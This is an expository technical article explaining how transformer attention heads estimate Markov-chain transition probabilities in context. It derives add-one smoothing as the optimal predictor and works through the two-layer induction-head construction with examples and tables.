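# How transformer attention implements in-context n-gram and Markov-chain prediction

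## What does it take to predict a Markov chain from its own past?

Transformers are the neural networks behind most current language models. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, or abstract symbols in laboratory work) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Much of what it predicts depends on its weights, which are numbers adjusted during training and fixed afterwards. But a trained model also uses patterns in the sequence it is reading. If an invented name appears four times in a document, always before the same verb, the model gives that verb a higher probability the next time the name appears. Researchers call this in-context learning. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) traced it in very small models to components they named induction heads.

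Markov chains are useful for checking how exact such a mechanism is because their true probabilities are known, as is the best possible guess from a limited sample. In ordinary text, nobody knows the true probability of the next word. For this reason, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from random Markov chains in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, and a fair amount of later work has kept the task.

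### Chains, contexts and n-grams

In a Markov chain, the distribution of the next token depends only on the last few tokens and on nothing earlier. Take the case where only the last token matters, with a vocabulary of three. Nine probabilities then describe the chain completely:

| Current token | next is A | next is B | next is C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
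| C | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The chain generates a sequence by drawing each next token with the probabilities in the current token's row. The table is the chain's transition matrix, and each of its rows sums to 1. Over a long run of this chain, A, B and C make up about 0.396, 0.425 and 0.179 of the sequence. These long-run shares are the chain's stationary distribution.

The chain's order, k, is the number of past tokens that affect the next one. The context, u, is the last k tokens before the one to predict. With a vocabulary of V tokens, the transition matrix has one row for each of the V^k possible contexts. A ten-token vocabulary therefore needs 10 rows at order 1 and 1,000 at order 3.

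An n-gram is a run of n tokens, and an n-gram model predicts the last token from the n−1 before it. In a Markov chain of order k, the next token depends on the last k tokens, so predicting it takes (k+1)-grams. Order 1 takes bigrams and order 2 takes trigrams. Order 0, where every token is drawn independently from the same distribution, takes unigrams. Papers on transformers use both n-gram size and Markov order, so it is easy to misread a result by one token.

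N-gram models long predate neural networks. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example of guessing the word after "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully". A bigram model uses only "beautifully" to make the guess. This is a crude approximation for English, but in an order-1 Markov chain the current state is enough to predict the next one as well as possible, provided the transition matrix is known.

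### A new chain for every sequence

If every training sequence came from the table above, a model could store the table's nine numbers in its weights and predict as well as possible from the current token alone. To prevent this, researchers draw a new random matrix for each sequence. *From Markov to Laplace* (Bondaschi, Rajaraman et al., 2025) describes the procedure. The paper is mainly about a different architecture, Mamba, but the data are the same. The procedure draws each row of the matrix at random, the first k tokens uniformly, and each later token from the row for the k tokens before it. The model receives the tokens but never the matrix, so it has to estimate the transitions from the sequence so far.

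The number of different transition matrices used in training matters a good deal. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, drew every training sequence from a fixed set of between 4 and 2,048 chains, so a model could rely on recalling them. Lepage, Mary and Picard (2025), in *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning*, tested on matrices not used in training. They found that above a threshold in transformer size and training set size, the model estimates transitions from context instead of memorising the training patterns. Drawing a new matrix for every sequence is the limiting case, with an unlimited number of chains. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) still takes this approach with its source parameters.

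It remains to say what a random row is. A row for three tokens is like a stick of length 1 in three pieces. Cut the stick at two places, each picked uniformly at random, and the lengths of the pieces give a random row, with no row likelier than any other. The Dirichlet distribution generalises this. It is a probability distribution over rows, with a density proportional to

p₁^(α−1) · p₂^(α−1) · … · p_V^(α−1),

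where p₁ to p_V are the entries of the row and α is a positive number. At α = 1 the density is flat, which is the stick with random cuts. A small α favours lopsided rows, where one or two tokens take nearly all the probability, while a large α favours rows close to uniform. Edelman and colleagues mostly used α = 1 with two or three tokens. They also drew each row independently of the others, so that nothing one learns about the row for A says anything about the row for B.

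The prior is the distribution from which the chains are drawn. It is the only thing a model can usefully store in its weights here, because it is the same for every sequence.

### Counting

Suppose the sequence so far is

A B A C A B B A

and the task is to predict the ninth token, knowing that the chain has order 1. The current context is the final A. There are three earlier places where something followed an A: twice it was B and once it was C. The obvious estimate is that the next token is A with probability 0, B with probability 2/3 and C with probability 1/3.

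N(u, m) is the number of times token m has followed context u in the sequence so far, and N(u) is the number of times any token has followed u. The counting estimator is N(u, m) / N(u). In the example, N(A, B) = 2, N(A, C) = 1 and N(A, A) = 0. N(A) is 3 because the last of the four A's in the sequence has no successor yet.

A simpler method, the order-0 estimate, ignores the order of the tokens and predicts each one in proportion to how often it has occurred. The eight tokens include four A's, three B's and one C, so the estimates are 1/2, 3/8 and 1/8. This puts half the probability on A, the only token that has never followed A. Bondaschi and colleagues give a starker example with the sequences 0 1 0 1 0 1 and 0 0 0 1 1 1. Both end in 1 and contain each token three times, so a predictor that keeps only token totals must make the same prediction for both. Yet 1 has always been followed by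 0 in the first sequence and by 1 in the second.

Longer contexts usually have fewer past occurrences to count. If the chain had order 2, the context would be B A, and the only earlier B A was followed by C. Counting would then predict C with certainty from a single observation.

Certainty is a problem even at order 1. The estimate for A after A is exactly 0, and all that supports it is that three draws failed to produce an A. Add-α smoothing repairs this by adding α to every count before dividing:

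(N(u, m) + α) / (N(u) + αV).

Laplace (or add-one) smoothing sets α = 1, so the counts 0, 2, 1 become 1, 3, 2 and the total becomes 6.

| Prediction for the token after the final A | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single-token frequencies | 1/2 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| Counting | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Add-one smoothing | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

### Scoring a prediction

To say which row of that table is best, one needs a measure of how far a predicted distribution is from the right one. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a reference distribution p and a prediction q it is

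KL(p‖q) = Σ p(m) · log( p(m) / q(m) ),

summed over all tokens m. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

If the example sequence came from the chain in the first table, the true probabilities after A are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The KL divergence from this distribution, in nats, is about 0.027 for add-one smoothing and about 0.38 for the single-token frequencies. It is infinite for counting, which gives zero probability to a token whose true probability is 0.1. With more data, the counting estimator converges on the true row, but the single-token frequencies converge on the stationary distribution, which leaves a divergence of about 0.22 for context A however long the sequence gets.

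KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. Park and colleagues put the model's prediction first and the truth second, and weight each row of the transition matrix by how often the chain visits it. With this order, a token with predicted probability zero drops out of the sum, so the counting estimate in the example is only about 0.11 from the truth. Comparing KL figures from different papers therefore requires checking which order each paper uses.

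Even the best predictor has a positive KL divergence from the truth, because it has only a finite sample to learn from. A model's distance from the true matrix is therefore hard to interpret by itself. One has to compare it with the distance that a good estimator achieves on the same sequences, or measure how far the model's output is from the estimator's. Edelman and colleagues do both.

### Why the best predictor adds α

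In this task, add-one smoothing is the Bayes-optimal predictor, meaning it has the lowest expected loss over chains drawn from the prior, so the choice of 1 is not arbitrary. This result has a short proof.

During training the loss at each position is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next (the cross-entropy loss). Fix a sequence so far. Many different matrices could have produced it, some more plausibly than others. Let q* be the distribution of the next token averaged over all of these matrices, each weighted by how probable it is in the light of the sequence. If the model predicts q, its expected loss is

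−Σ q*(m) · log q(m) = KL(q*‖q) + H(q*),

where H(q*) is the entropy of q*, a quantity that the model cannot influence. The loss is lowest when the KL term is zero, and that happens only at q = q*. This also gives a practical reading of loss curves: the gap between a model's loss and the optimal loss is the average KL divergence from the optimal prediction to the model's.

What is left is to work out q*. Only the tokens that followed the current context u bear on the row for u, because the rows are independent draws. Call the entries of that row p₁ to p_V. Given the row, the probability of the successors that u has actually had is the product of p_m^N(u, m) over all tokens m. Bayes' rule says to multiply this by the prior density, which is the product of p_m^(α−1). The exponents add, and the result is proportional to the product of

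p_m^(N(u, m) + α − 1).

This is another Dirichlet distribution, with N(u, m) + α where the prior had α. The mean of a Dirichlet distribution is each parameter divided by the sum of the parameters, so the average value of p_m is

(N(u, m) + α) / (N(u) + αV),

which is add-α smoothing. Bondaschi and colleagues carry out the integral explicitly for a vocabulary of two, and D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, state the result for any order and any vocabulary. The α that one adds to the counts is the same α that shaped the random rows. A flat prior calls for add-one smoothing. If the chains tended to have lopsided rows, say with α = 0.1, the best prediction in the running example would be about 0.03, 0.64 and 0.33, much closer to raw counting.

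Add-α smoothing is a weighted average of the counting estimate and the uniform distribution 1/V. The counting estimate has weight N(u) / (N(u) + αV), and the uniform distribution has the rest. In the example both weights are one half, so the 0 for token A becomes half of 1/3. After 300 observed transitions out of A, the uniform part would have a weight of about 1%. The 2026 paper *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context* treats forecasting a physical system as bigram counting over discrete states, and likewise finds that the estimate improves with more observations, as 1/C for a context of length C.

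The claim that add-one smoothing is optimal depends on two conditions. The minor one, which the proof needs, is that the first k tokens carry no information about the matrix. This holds when they are drawn uniformly. Edelman and colleagues instead drew the first token from the chain's stationary distribution, so a sequence that starts with A is slight evidence that the chain visits A often. Add-one smoothing ignores this evidence, but they point out that the difference becomes negligible as the sequence grows.

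The other condition is that the chains come from the assumed prior, and this fails badly outside controlled experiments. Jurafsky and Martin give an example from a corpus of restaurant queries with a vocabulary of 1,446 words. The word "to" follows "want" in 608 of 927 cases, a frequency of 0.66, but add-one smoothing lowers the estimate to 0.26 because it gives so much probability to pairs that never occurred. Rows of English bigram probabilities look nothing like random draws from that prior, and language modellers have turned to other smoothing methods, most of which also use shorter contexts.

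### The parts of a transformer

To solve the task, a model has to find the earlier occurrences of the current context, count how often each token followed them, add a constant to each count and normalise. A transformer must do this with a small set of operations.

The network begins by turning each token into a vector, a list of numbers that represents it internally. These vectors don't encode the tokens' positions, so the network needs positional information as well. The simplest method adds a different learned vector at each position. Edelman and colleagues instead use relative positions, which give the network the distance between two tokens. This is convenient for Markov chains because "one step back" means the same thing everywhere in the sequence.

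The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and in each layer the central operation is attention. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) defines it in terms of queries, keys and values. From the vector at each position, the layer computes three new vectors with three learned matrices. The query represents what the position is looking for, the key is what other positions compare their queries with, and the value is what the position passes on if it attracts attention. To update position i, take the dot product of its query with the key of every position j up to and including i, and divide by the square root of the key's dimension. This gives one score s_j for each position. Positions after i get a score of minus infinity, so that the model cannot look ahead. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights:

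weight of position j = exp(s_j) / Σ exp(s_i′), summed over all positions i′.

The weights are positive and sum to 1. For example, scores of 0, 0 and 2 become weights of roughly 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79. Adding the same number to every score leaves the weights unchanged, so only the differences between scores matter. The output is the weighted average of the values, which can serve as a conditional frequency if the weights fall on the right positions.

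Such a unit, with its own three matrices, is called an attention head. A layer usually has several heads. Elhage and colleagues showed that one can treat the heads in a layer as independent, each adding its own output to a running total at every position. This total, which they call the residual stream, is the original token vector plus everything earlier layers have added to it. A head in a later layer reads from the stream, so it can use what a head in an earlier layer wrote there.

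After attention, most transformers apply a feedforward block, also called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which consists of two learned matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them. It processes each position separately. As Jurafsky and Martin stress, only attention brings in information from other positions, so anything that resembles counting over a sequence has to use attention. For this reason, several Markov chain studies leave out the feedforward block, including Edelman and colleagues in their main experiments. This makes the networks much easier to analyze, but less like the language models in everyday use.

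A final matrix turns the last vector at the current position into one number per vocabulary token, its logit, and another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Since the softmax exponentiates, the logits have to be the logarithms of the predicted probabilities, up to a shared additive constant. In the running example, a transformer could output the add-one prediction by producing the logits log 1, log 3 and log 2, the logarithms of the smoothed counts. The softmax would then recover the counts and divide them by 6. Plain counting would need a logit of log 0, or minus infinity, for token A, which finite weights cannot produce exactly.

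## How can a softmax-weighted average compute a conditional frequency?

An attention head can compute a conditional frequency because it is an average. Suppose each token is a one-hot vector, with a 1 in that token's slot and 0 everywhere else. In the running example, A B A C A B B A, the tokens that followed an earlier A are B, C and B, or (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0). Their average is (0, 2/3, 1/3), which is the counting estimate. So a head computes a conditional frequency if it spreads its attention evenly over the positions that follow an earlier occurrence of the current context and ignores the rest. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so a head can only approximate ignoring the other positions.

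### The formula for one head

For an order-1 chain, an earlier layer must first copy the previous token into every position from the second onwards, so that each of these positions stores its own token and the one before it. At the last position, the query is the current token. The key at each position j is the stored previous token, and the value is the token at j. Position j then gets a high score when its previous token equals the current token, and it contributes the token at j, which is the one that came next.

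Edelman and colleagues give matrices that do this. Each position has a vector made of three blocks of V numbers, where V is the vocabulary size: one block for its own token, one for the previous token and an empty one for the head's output. The query matrix selects the first block and multiplies it by a constant c, the key matrix selects the second block, and the value matrix copies the position's own token into the third. The dot product of two one-hot vectors is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 if they differ. After division by the square root of the vector's dimension, a match scores c/√(3V), which is the attention scale β, and a non-match scores 0. With a vocabulary of three tokens, c = 6 gives β = 2.

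The softmax turns these scores into weights proportional to e^β for a match and 1 for a non-match. Positions 2 to T compete for attention, and N(u) of them are matches. Let C(m) be the number of these positions that hold token m, whatever came before it. N(u, m) of them are matches and C(m) − N(u, m) are not, so the head's output for token m is

(e^β N(u, m) + C(m) − N(u, m)) / (e^β N(u) + T − 1 − N(u)).

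This is a frequency in which each match counts e^β times as much as a non-match. In the running example, the current token is A and the scores are as follows.

| Position | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Previous token (key) | A | B | A | C | A | B | B |
| Own token (value) | B | A | C | A | B | B | A |
| Score | β | 0 | β | 0 | β | 0 | 0 |

There are three matches and four non-matches, so the denominator is 3e^β + 4. Two matches and one non-match hold a B, so B has probability (2e^β + 1)/(3e^β + 4). C appears once, at a match, and has probability e^β/(3e^β + 4). A appears three times, only at non-matches, and has probability 3/(3e^β + 4).

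| Output for | β = 0 | β = 2 | β = 4 | β → ∞ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3/7 ≈ 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0 |
| B | 3/7 ≈ 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 2/3 |
| C | 1/7 ≈ 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1/3 |

At β = 0 every position has the same weight, and the formula reduces to C(m)/(T − 1), the single-token frequencies. (They are 3/7, 3/7 and 1/7 here instead of 1/2, 3/8 and 1/8 because the first token has no predecessor and does not compete.) As β grows, the terms with e^β swamp the others and the output tends to N(u, m)/N(u), the counting estimator. Writing γ for e^β − 1 shows what happens in between:

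output for m = (γ N(u, m) + C(m)) / (γ N(u) + T − 1).

The head's output is a weighted average of the counting estimate and the single-token frequencies, with weight γN(u) / (γN(u) + T − 1) on the counting estimate. In the example, that weight is 73% at β = 2. D'Angelo and colleagues give a formula that covers every order, and its order-1 case is the same weighted average.

The first position has no predecessor, so a copying head there can attend only to the position itself. It would store A as the predecessor of A, and this false transition would change the limiting estimate to 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. D'Angelo and colleagues avoid this by giving the earliest positions a very large negative score. The head also can't estimate a conditional frequency when the current token has never had a successor. In A B A C, nothing has followed the final C, so no position matches, all scores are 0 and the head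 returns single-token frequencies at every β. The counting estimator is undefined in this case, and *Transformers on Markov Data* (Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues, 2024) defines it only for contexts with at least one match.

The derivation also assumes that every match gets exactly the same score, which matters more as β grows. At β = 10, a 5% difference between the scores of two matches becomes a difference of 0.5 in the exponent, enough to make one successor count about 1.6 times as much as the other. D'Angelo and colleagues give a reason to expect equal scores. In their tasks, renaming the tokens leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. They prove that training from a starting point with the same symmetry can then only produce comparisons that test whether two tokens are equal, with the same strength for all tokens. The proof covers idealised, continuous training of an attention-only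 network whose first layer already copies the right tokens, so it is suggestive at most for ordinary networks.

### How large β has to be

Whatever attention goes to non-matches distorts the estimate. From the formula, this leaked share is

(T − 1 − N(u)) / (e^β N(u) + T − 1 − N(u)),

which is at most e^(−β) times the ratio of non-matches to matches. In the example it is 15% at β = 2 and 2.4% at β = 4. Solving for β gives the scale that keeps the leak at or below a chosen tolerance ε:

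β ≥ ln( (T − 1 − N(u)) / N(u) ) + ln( (1 − ε) / ε ).

Only the first term depends on the sequence. For a context with a single match, that term is ln(T − 2), which grows without limit as T increases. For a context that makes up a fixed fraction of the sequence, the ratio of non-matches to matches doesn't change with length, so the required β doesn't either. The table gives the scale needed to hold the leak to 1%.

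| Sequence length T | Context seen once | Context at a third of positions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 9.2 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 11.5 | 5.3 |
| 10,000 | 13.8 | 5.3 |

These values are modest because the softmax exponentiates its scores. Keeping the leak to 1/T for a context seen once takes a β of about 2 ln T. Rajaraman and colleagues report a similar requirement for their version of the circuit, which comes within O(1/T) of exact counting when numbers are stored to O(log T) bits of precision.

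The constant 5.3 applies only to a fixed tolerance, though. If β stays fixed, more data does not shrink the leak for a common context. For example, in the three-token chain from the start of this report, a head with β = 2 predicts A, B and C after an A with probabilities that settle at about 0.18, 0.55 and 0.27 as the sequence grows. The true row is 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, so the KL divergence from the truth stays at about 0.027 nats. To converge on the true row, β has to keep growing with T, although for common contexts it can grow arbitrarily slowly.

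Nor is the largest possible β the best one. D'Angelo and colleagues look for the value at which the leak does the job of add-α smoothing. Dividing the blended formula by γ shows that the leak adds C(m)/γ to each count, and they choose β so that this addition is α on average. For order 1 the result is approximately

β = ln( 1 + (T − 2)/(αV) ).

With three tokens and α = 1, the approximate best scale is 4.2 at length 200 and 6.5 at length 2,000. The best scale in this task therefore also grows like log T, but the softmax still intentionally leaks some weight to non-matching positions. The derivation replaces several random counts with their averages, and the paper does not derive the exact optimum.

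The same logarithm appears in work on long inputs that doesn't involve Markov chains. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives it as the requirement for keeping a fixed share of attention on one relevant token among many irrelevant ones. In *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove a sharper version for a layer in which one position has the top score and all n − 1 others tie below it. If the score gap is smaller than log n, the attention becomes nearly uniform as n grows. If it is larger, nearly all of the attention goes to the top position, and at the threshold that position gets half. A head with one match behaves in the same way, with the half-way point at β = ln(T − 2). The required β still grows logarithmically if a fixed number of positions tie for the top score, as when a context has been seen five times.

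The required scale grows as log T here because all the non-matches score the same fixed distance below the match. More generally, Hayase and Karakida (2026) show in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* that the required scale depends on how many other scores lie within each distance of the top one. Real attention scores are spread out, and the fitted growth rates differ from log n, where n is the context length. In Qwen-7B-Chat, a language model trained on windows of 8,192 tokens, predictions on longer windows were best when the scale grew roughly as (log n)² to (log n)^2.5. When they trained a 124-million-parameter GPT model with a learnable scale for every context length, the learned values grew more like the square root of log n.

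### The same formula as kernel regression

Statisticians had this estimator long before transformers. To predict y at a point x from past pairs (x_i, y_i), the Nadaraya–Watson estimator of 1964 averages the past y values and gives more weight to those whose x_i lies close to x:

estimate at x = Σ K(x, x_i) y_i / Σ K(x, x_i).

K is the kernel, often the Gaussian exp(−‖x − x_i‖² / (2σ²)), where the bandwidth σ sets how quickly a point's weight falls with distance. Let x be the current token, x_i the stored previous token at position i, and y_i the token at i, all one-hot. The squared distance between two one-hot vectors is 0 if they are equal and 2 if they are not, so the Gaussian kernel gives a match weight 1 and a non-match weight exp(−1/σ²). After normalization, these are the head's attention weights with β = 1/σ². A head with β = 0 corresponds to infinite bandwidth, and the counting estimator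 is the limit as σ approaches 0.

*Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2024) gives a statistical derivation that explains why this average should estimate a conditional probability. The expected y given x is the integral of y times the joint density of x and y, divided by the density of x, and the derivation replaces both densities with kernel estimates. For tokens and a very narrow kernel, these estimates are the frequency of the pair (u, m) and the frequency of u, so their ratio is N(u, m)/N(u). According to the same paper, statisticians have long allowed kernels that treat their two arguments differently. The head needs such a kernel because its query depends on a position's own token, while its key depends on the preceding token.

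A classical kernel fixes similarity in advance by distance, whereas an attention head learns it, as *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) points out. The learned part can be just the bandwidth. *In-Context Learning with Transformers* (2024) shows this for softmax attention trained on regression problems, where a narrower window has the usual effect of lowering the bias and raising the variance. In a Markov chain, the bias comes from weight that leaks to non-matching positions, and the variance comes from averaging only a few matches.

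Kernel weighting can also help when exact matches are rare. A language model's vocabulary has roughly 30,000 to 100,000 tokens. In *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026) point out that with a vocabulary of V tokens, a context of r tokens appears on average T/V^r times in a document of T tokens. With 30,000 tokens in the vocabulary and r = 2, a document would need 900 million tokens to contain the average context once. They assume that each token has an embedding, a vector that places similar tokens near each other, and that similar contexts have similar continuations. Under these assumptions, they construct a transformer whose second attention layer is a Nadaraya–Watson estimator over all earlier contexts, so the successors of similar contexts also count as evidence. This doesn't help in the laboratory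 task, because any two different one-hot tokens are equally far apart and the rows of the random matrix are independent draws.

### Probabilities where the network needs logarithms

The head outputs probabilities, but the network's final softmax needs their logarithms as input. If it receives the probabilities directly, it turns the counting estimate (0, 2/3, 1/3) into about (0.23, 0.45, 0.32), which is much too flat.

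In a footnote, Edelman and colleagues replace the logarithm with a linear function. The last matrix turns each probability x into ax + b, and they report that this can come close to the Bayes-optimal loss. The constant b shifts every logit equally, so only a affects the prediction. With a = 1.6, the counting estimate from the example becomes 0.18, 0.52 and 0.30, close to the Bayes-optimal prediction of 0.17, 0.50 and 0.33. Token A no longer has zero probability, since softmax gives a positive probability to a logit of 0.

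Multiplying the head's output by a constant a gives only approximate logits. In a long sequence, the output after an A approaches the true row, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The best a for that row is about 3.1, which gives predictions of 0.13, 0.62 and 0.25, with a KL divergence of about 0.01 nats that more data cannot remove. The best a also changes with the row and the amount of data, but the network uses a single value. The error is worse for rare tokens. Probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001 need logits that differ by 2.3, which requires an a of about 256, and the same a would turn a comparison of 0.5 with 0.4 into near certainty. Linear scaling is tolerable with two or three tokens and rows drawn uniformly at random, but it would fail for something like English, where most continuations have tiny probabilities that differ by orders of magnitude.

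Proofs tend to avoid the problem of converting the head's average into logits. Rajaraman and colleagues replace the final softmax with a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, so the average is itself the prediction. The construction of D'Angelo and colleagues also uses the average directly as the prediction. These results establish that attention can compute the conditional frequency, but they don't show how a network with an ordinary softmax output would do the conversion.

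An MLP after the head is the natural candidate, since it can apply a nonlinear function such as an approximate logarithm to the head's output. Kong and colleagues use MLPs in their construction, though for a different conversion. In their model of text, each logit is a sum of dot products with the candidate token's embedding. One of these involves a vector that depends on the document, and the attention average estimates that vector's direction. The MLP that follows can then approximately rescale the estimate to the correct fixed length, which is also a nonlinear operation. Such constructions don't show that trained networks use their MLPs this way, and the attention-only networks of Edelman and colleagues get near the optimal loss without MLPs.

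### What averaging throws away

If the current context has occurred once before, followed by B, a head with very large β outputs (0, 1, 0). It gives the same output if the context has occurred a hundred times, always followed by B. The softmax divides by the number of matches, N(u), so the output does not show how often the context has occurred.

But the best prediction depends on N(u). With three tokens and a flat prior, add-one smoothing gives B a probability of 1/2 after one observation and 101/103, about 0.98, after a hundred. Any later layer that receives only the head's output has to make the same prediction in both cases. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (Chedid, 2026) splits a model's excess loss into the information lost before the final prediction step and the error that step makes with the information it has. A better final step could supply the missing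 logarithm, but no final step can recover a count missing from its input. If the two cases were equally likely, the best single prediction would give B a probability of about 0.74, and not knowing which case applies would add about 0.18 nats to the average loss.

Without the softmax, the attention layer would preserve the count. Edelman and colleagues drop it in a simplified model they use for their theory, and the model's output for token m is the raw count N(u, m). Because this count isn't divided by N(u), the output grows as the sequence gets longer.

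At moderate β, the softmax head gives the counting estimate a weight of γN(u) / (γN(u) + T − 1). This weight rises with N(u), so a rare context pulls the output towards the single-token frequencies. At length 200 and β = 4, the weight is 21% for a context seen once and 96% for one seen a hundred times, compared with 25% and 97% under add-one smoothing. But the head falls back on the single-token frequencies, while add-one smoothing falls back on the uniform distribution. A BOS token can supply the uniform part by drawing a fixed attention score in every sequence.

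## Why does the computation need two attention layers?

The matching head needs each position to store the previous token, and only attention can copy that token over. Another head has to do this before the matching head computes its keys, so the two heads must be in different layers.

### From copying one continuation to averaging them all

Elhage and colleagues discovered this pair of heads in two-layer, attention-only transformers, before anyone used it to explain Markov chains. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues then tracked it through the training of 34 transformers of different sizes in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). In their account, a previous-token head copies information from each token into the position after it. The induction head, in a later layer, uses this information to find an earlier occurrence of the current token, attends to the token that followed it, and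 raises that token's probability. If A B appeared earlier and the sequence now ends in A, the pair predicts B.

Olsson and colleagues identified such heads using random tokens repeated in the same order. Knowing which words usually go together doesn't help predict such a sequence, so a head that predicts the repetition must be using the sequence itself.

The original induction head copies a single continuation. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, define its rule as outputting, at each position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token. This works well for text that repeats itself, but in a Markov chain the last successor is only one random draw. If the current token's true transition probabilities are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the last successor matches the next token with probability 0.1² +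 0.6² + 0.3² = 0.46, and a model that put all its probability on the copied token would have infinite loss whenever the two differ. The statistical induction head of Edelman and colleagues instead averages the successors of all earlier occurrences of the current token.

Softmax attention averages over all matches by default, because they have equal scores. To copy only the latest match, a head needs only a tie-breaker. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of hand-built transformers, adds a tiny bias to the scores that favours later positions. It also includes a version that predicts the most frequent successor. This version is more complicated than the averaging head, although it outputs less information, because it has to count every pair of tokens separately and compare the counts in a feedforward layer.

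### The construction, layer by layer

In the three-block vectors of Edelman and colleagues, only the first block, which holds the position's own token, has anything in it at the start. In the running example, A B A C A B B A, position 6 holds a B, so its vector is initially

(0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0).

The first layer has one previous-token head, which must give a high score to the position one step back, whatever token is there. Its query matrix is zero, so the current token doesn't affect the score. The query is then just a vector that depends on distance, with all ones for the position one step back and all zeros for every other position. The key is the one-hot token multiplied by a large constant c. The dot product of an all-ones vector with any one-hot vector is 1, so the score one step back is c (divided, as usual, by the square root of the vector's dimension), and all other scores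 are 0.

The value matrix copies the attended token from the first block to the second. As c grows, the head's output at each position approaches the one-hot vector of the previous token. The residual stream adds this to what was there before, and position 6 becomes

(0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0),

which is a B preceded by an A. Keeping the blocks apart matters. If the head wrote into the first block, position 6 would hold (1, 1, 0), and an A preceded by a B would look exactly the same.

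The second layer is the matching head from the previous section, which writes its average into the third block. At the last position of the example, the vector ends up as

(1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 2/3, 1/3).

The network's final matrix reads only the third block, which contains the counting estimate.

The network applies the same steps at every position, so it makes a prediction at each one. The table shows these predictions in the limit of large attention scales, next to the token the original copying rule would choose.

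| Position | Own token | Previous token, from layer 1 | Matches in layer 2 | Counting estimate | Copy of latest successor | Actual next token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | none | none | undefined | none | B |
| 2 | B | A | none | undefined | none | A |
| 3 | A | B | 2 | B 1 | B | C |
| 4 | C | A | none | undefined | none | A |
| 5 | A | C | 2, 4 | B 1/2, C 1/2 | C | B |
| 6 | B | A | 3 | A 1 | A | B |
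| 7 | B | B | 3, 7 | A 1/2, B 1/2 | B | A |
| 8 | A | B | 2, 4, 6 | B 2/3, C 1/3 | B | not yet known |

Position 7 is one of its own matches because it holds a B preceded by a B, which is evidence about what follows a B. In this short sequence, the copying rule happens to be wrong all four times it can be checked, while the counting estimate gives the correct token half the probability at positions 5 and 7. The table leaves the predecessor of position 1 empty, as in the construction of Yang and colleagues, where the copying layer returns zeros if there is nothing to copy. This prevents a false transition from being counted.

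The previous-token head needs a large attention scale of its own. It always has exactly one match, so it needs the same scale as a context seen once, about 11.5 at length 1,000 for a 1% leak. With a scale of 4, the head at position 1,000 would put only 5% of its attention on the previous token, and the second block would mostly contain single-token frequencies. A scale of 4 causes some distortion even in the eight-token example. The share of A in the second block is 0.98 at position 2 but 0.95 at position 6, because more positions share the attention later in the sequence. With a scale of 10 in the second layer, the match at position 2 would count about 1.4 times as much as the one at position 6.

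### What a single layer cannot compare

Olsson and colleagues point out that, without an earlier head, the key at a position cannot depend on the token before it. If the first token of the running example were C instead of A, position 2 would no longer follow an A, so its score for the query A should fall from β to 0. In a one-layer model that score cannot change, because the key at position 2 depends only on the token B and its position, which are both unchanged.

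If the model has no positional information, the consequence is easy to work out. Write w(u, m) for the exponential of the score that token m gets when the current token is u, v(m) for the value vector of m, and C(m) for the number of times m occurs in the sequence. The head's output is then

Σ C(m) w(u, m) v(m) / Σ C(m) w(u, m),

summed over all tokens m. It depends on the sequence only through the token totals and the current token. More heads would not help, and neither would an MLP after them, since all of them would work from the same totals. Such a model cannot tell apart the earlier pair of sequences, 0 1 0 1 0 1 and 0 0 0 1 1 1.

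Positional information helps a single attention layer a little. A head that attends one step back can show that the last two tokens were both A, which means that A has followed A at least once. A wide layer could copy the last dozen tokens to the final position, where an MLP could do the counting. But each copied token takes up room in the vector, so counting over the whole sequence this way would require room for every token.

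Olsson and colleagues tested whether the key is what one-layer models lack. They changed the architecture so that each head could mix a position's key with the preceding position's key, in a proportion learned in training. They measured in-context learning as the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. One-layer language models with mixed keys developed in-context learning, while ordinary ones barely did. A head that used only the preceding position's key would be the matching head, and a single layer could then compute the counting estimate. The experiment shows that a small change to the keys can at least partly replace the missing second layer. Because it used ordinary text, it doesn't show that such a model would learn to count transitions.

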